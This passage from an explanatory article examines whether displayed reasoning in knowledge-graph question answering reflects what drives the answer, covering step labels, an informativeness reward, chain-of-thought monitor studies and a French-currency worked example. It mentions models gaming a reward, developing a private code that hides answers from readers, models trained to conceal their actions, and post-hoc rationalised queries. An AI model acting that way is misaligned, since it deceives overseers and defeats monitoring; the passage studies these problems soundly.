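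The training data gives little reason to assume so. A larger model wrote the explanations and labels after seeing the question, the correct answer and the possible paths. Its labels mark which steps looked as if they came from the graph, in an explanation written to fit a known answer. The smaller model then learned to imitate these explanations and labels. People checked 150 of the explanations and found 86 per cent of those for WebQSP and 83 per cent of those for CWQ sound and factually correct, but they did not test whether the answers depended on the steps shown.

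Wu and colleagues then tested whether the labels affect accuracy. With paths from the graph, the model trained with labels gave a correct top answer on 87.1 per cent of WebQSP questions and 65.6 per cent of CWQ questions. Training without the labels raised these figures to 88.1 and 68.1 per cent. The labels therefore didn't improve accuracy and may have slightly reduced it, but a small loss would be acceptable if they gave accurate information about sources.

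Whether the step labels are accurate remains untested. Without any path, the same model got 76.6 per cent of WebQSP questions right. By the arithmetic used earlier for ChatGPT, it must have answered at least 63.7 per cent correctly both with and without paths, which is nearly three quarters of the questions it got right with paths. For these questions, a step labelled as coming from the graph could equally have come from the model's memory. A developer could test the labels by swapping a triple in the prompt. If the labels are accurate, steps labelled as coming from that triple should change, and steps labelled as inferred mostly shouldn't.

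### Rewarding reasoning that is informative about the answer

Bakker and Anwar train the reasoning itself, without labels or correct answers. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The reward for a chain depends on how much more likely its answer is after that chain than after the average chain for the same prompt:

reward = [log P(answer | question, its own chain) − log(average of P(answer | question, chain) over all the chains)] ÷ length of the answer in tokens

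Suppose the model writes four chains, and the answer "the euro" has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.45, so for a one-token answer the reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.69. If the answer's probability is 0.98 after every chain, the reward is zero.

The reward is a small swap test, since it measures whether exchanging one chain for another changes the probability of the answer. This limits its use in graph systems. On the Paris question, nearly every chain leads to "the euro", so the reward is close to zero for any chain and the model would learn almost nothing from it. Easy questions, where post-hoc rationalisation is most likely, would therefore contribute least to training.

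Two further parts of the method keep the model from gaming the reward. The training concentrates on the least informative chains, so that the model can't raise its average reward by improving chains that are already good. It also limits how much the model's answer to a given chain may change, since the model could otherwise develop a private code in which an innocent-looking phrase stands for an answer.

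Unlike *KG-TRACES*, this study tested in two ways whether the answer depends on the displayed reasoning. Bakker and Anwar first looked for consequential spans, stretches of reasoning that shift the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On hard science questions, they started from a model that earlier training had pushed towards very short reasoning, and the share of its chains with at least one such span rose from 37.4 per cent to 40.9 or 41.9 per cent, depending on the setting. On ethical judgements, the share rose from 15 to 18 per cent, and from 24 to 32 per cent when the prompt contained a cue. All these increases are within the margins of error, and on the ethical judgements the chains also became about twice as long.

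They also cut chains of reasoning short and measured how much the outcome changed. The reasoning's effect increased on a coding task and in a customer-support scenario, where researchers had deliberately trained models to hide what they were doing. It didn't increase on three safety benchmarks, although a monitor that read the reasoning there got better at predicting whether the response would be safe.

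Two other studies also suggest that reasoning can become more useful to a reader without having more influence on the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a monitor can work only if the reasoning carries information about the output, but that this isn't enough. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that when reasoning is easier to monitor, the answer often attends less to it, though attention is only a rough sign of whether the model uses the reasoning.

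None of these experiments used a knowledge graph. A model trained this way might write chains that reveal more about how it uses a supplied path, but someone would have to test that.

### One wrong relation in three systems

Take the Paris question again, and suppose that the graph contains both (France, currency, euro) and (France, former currency, French franc). Each system makes the same mistake and picks "former currency". In the prompt-only system, the retriever supplies the wrong path. In the path-constrained system, the small model writes it, which the tree allows because the relation exists. In the query system, the model puts the relation into the query. From the way the systems work, one would expect the reader to see something like this:

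| System | Path or query on display | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Paris → capital of → France → former currency → French franc | "The euro" or "the French franc" |
| Path-constrained, with an unrestricted final step | The same path, probably among several others | "The euro" or "the French franc" |
| Query-executing | Start at Paris, follow "capital of", then "former currency" | "French franc" |

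The prompt-only system may well give the right answer, because the model can recall the euro from memory. The reader then has a correct answer and a path that contradicts it, or a fluent explanation that doesn't mention the path. In the path-constrained system, an automatic check would approve the path, since every triple in it exists. The general model may still answer "the euro", either from memory or because another of the ten paths leads there, and the display doesn't show which.

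The query system is the only one certain to give a wrong answer, but it is also the only one certain to display the cause of the error, the word "former". A reader who spots that word knows what went wrong, and a developer can fix the choice of relation and expect the answer to change. The prompt-only system is better for a casual user who wants to know about French money, while the query system is better for a bank that has to explain and correct its answers.

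An error that leaves the query without a result can produce the opposite outcome. Suppose a model that writes queries without restrictions uses the relation "mints", which isn't in the graph. The query returns nothing. If the system then answers from the model's memory, the reader sees "the euro", and displaying the failed query alongside it would make the answer appear to come from the graph.

### Why the model chose that query

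The query system shows every step from the query to the answer, but not why the model chose that query. The model may have picked "former currency" because it misread the question, because that relation came first in the list, or because its training data often mentions France and the franc together. The project page for *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists the interpretability of the translation stage as an open challenge.

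A model can also choose a correct query for a bad reason. If it already has "the euro" in its weights, it might try several relations and keep "currency" because it leads to the expected answer. The answer would follow from a valid query, but the choice of query would be a post-hoc rationalisation. If the graph wrongly listed the yen, such a model might discard the correct relation and look for another route to the euro.

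A developer can make this less likely by having the model write the whole query from only the question and a list of relation names, before it sees any results. If a system does show the model results along the way, the developer can test it by changing the currency in the graph to the yen and checking whether the model still writes the same query. As a control, the developer can rerun the question on the unchanged graph, since the query may vary between runs anyway. If the model explains its choice, for instance by saying it used "currency" because the question asks about money, that explanation is stated reasoning like any other, and running the query does not confirm it.
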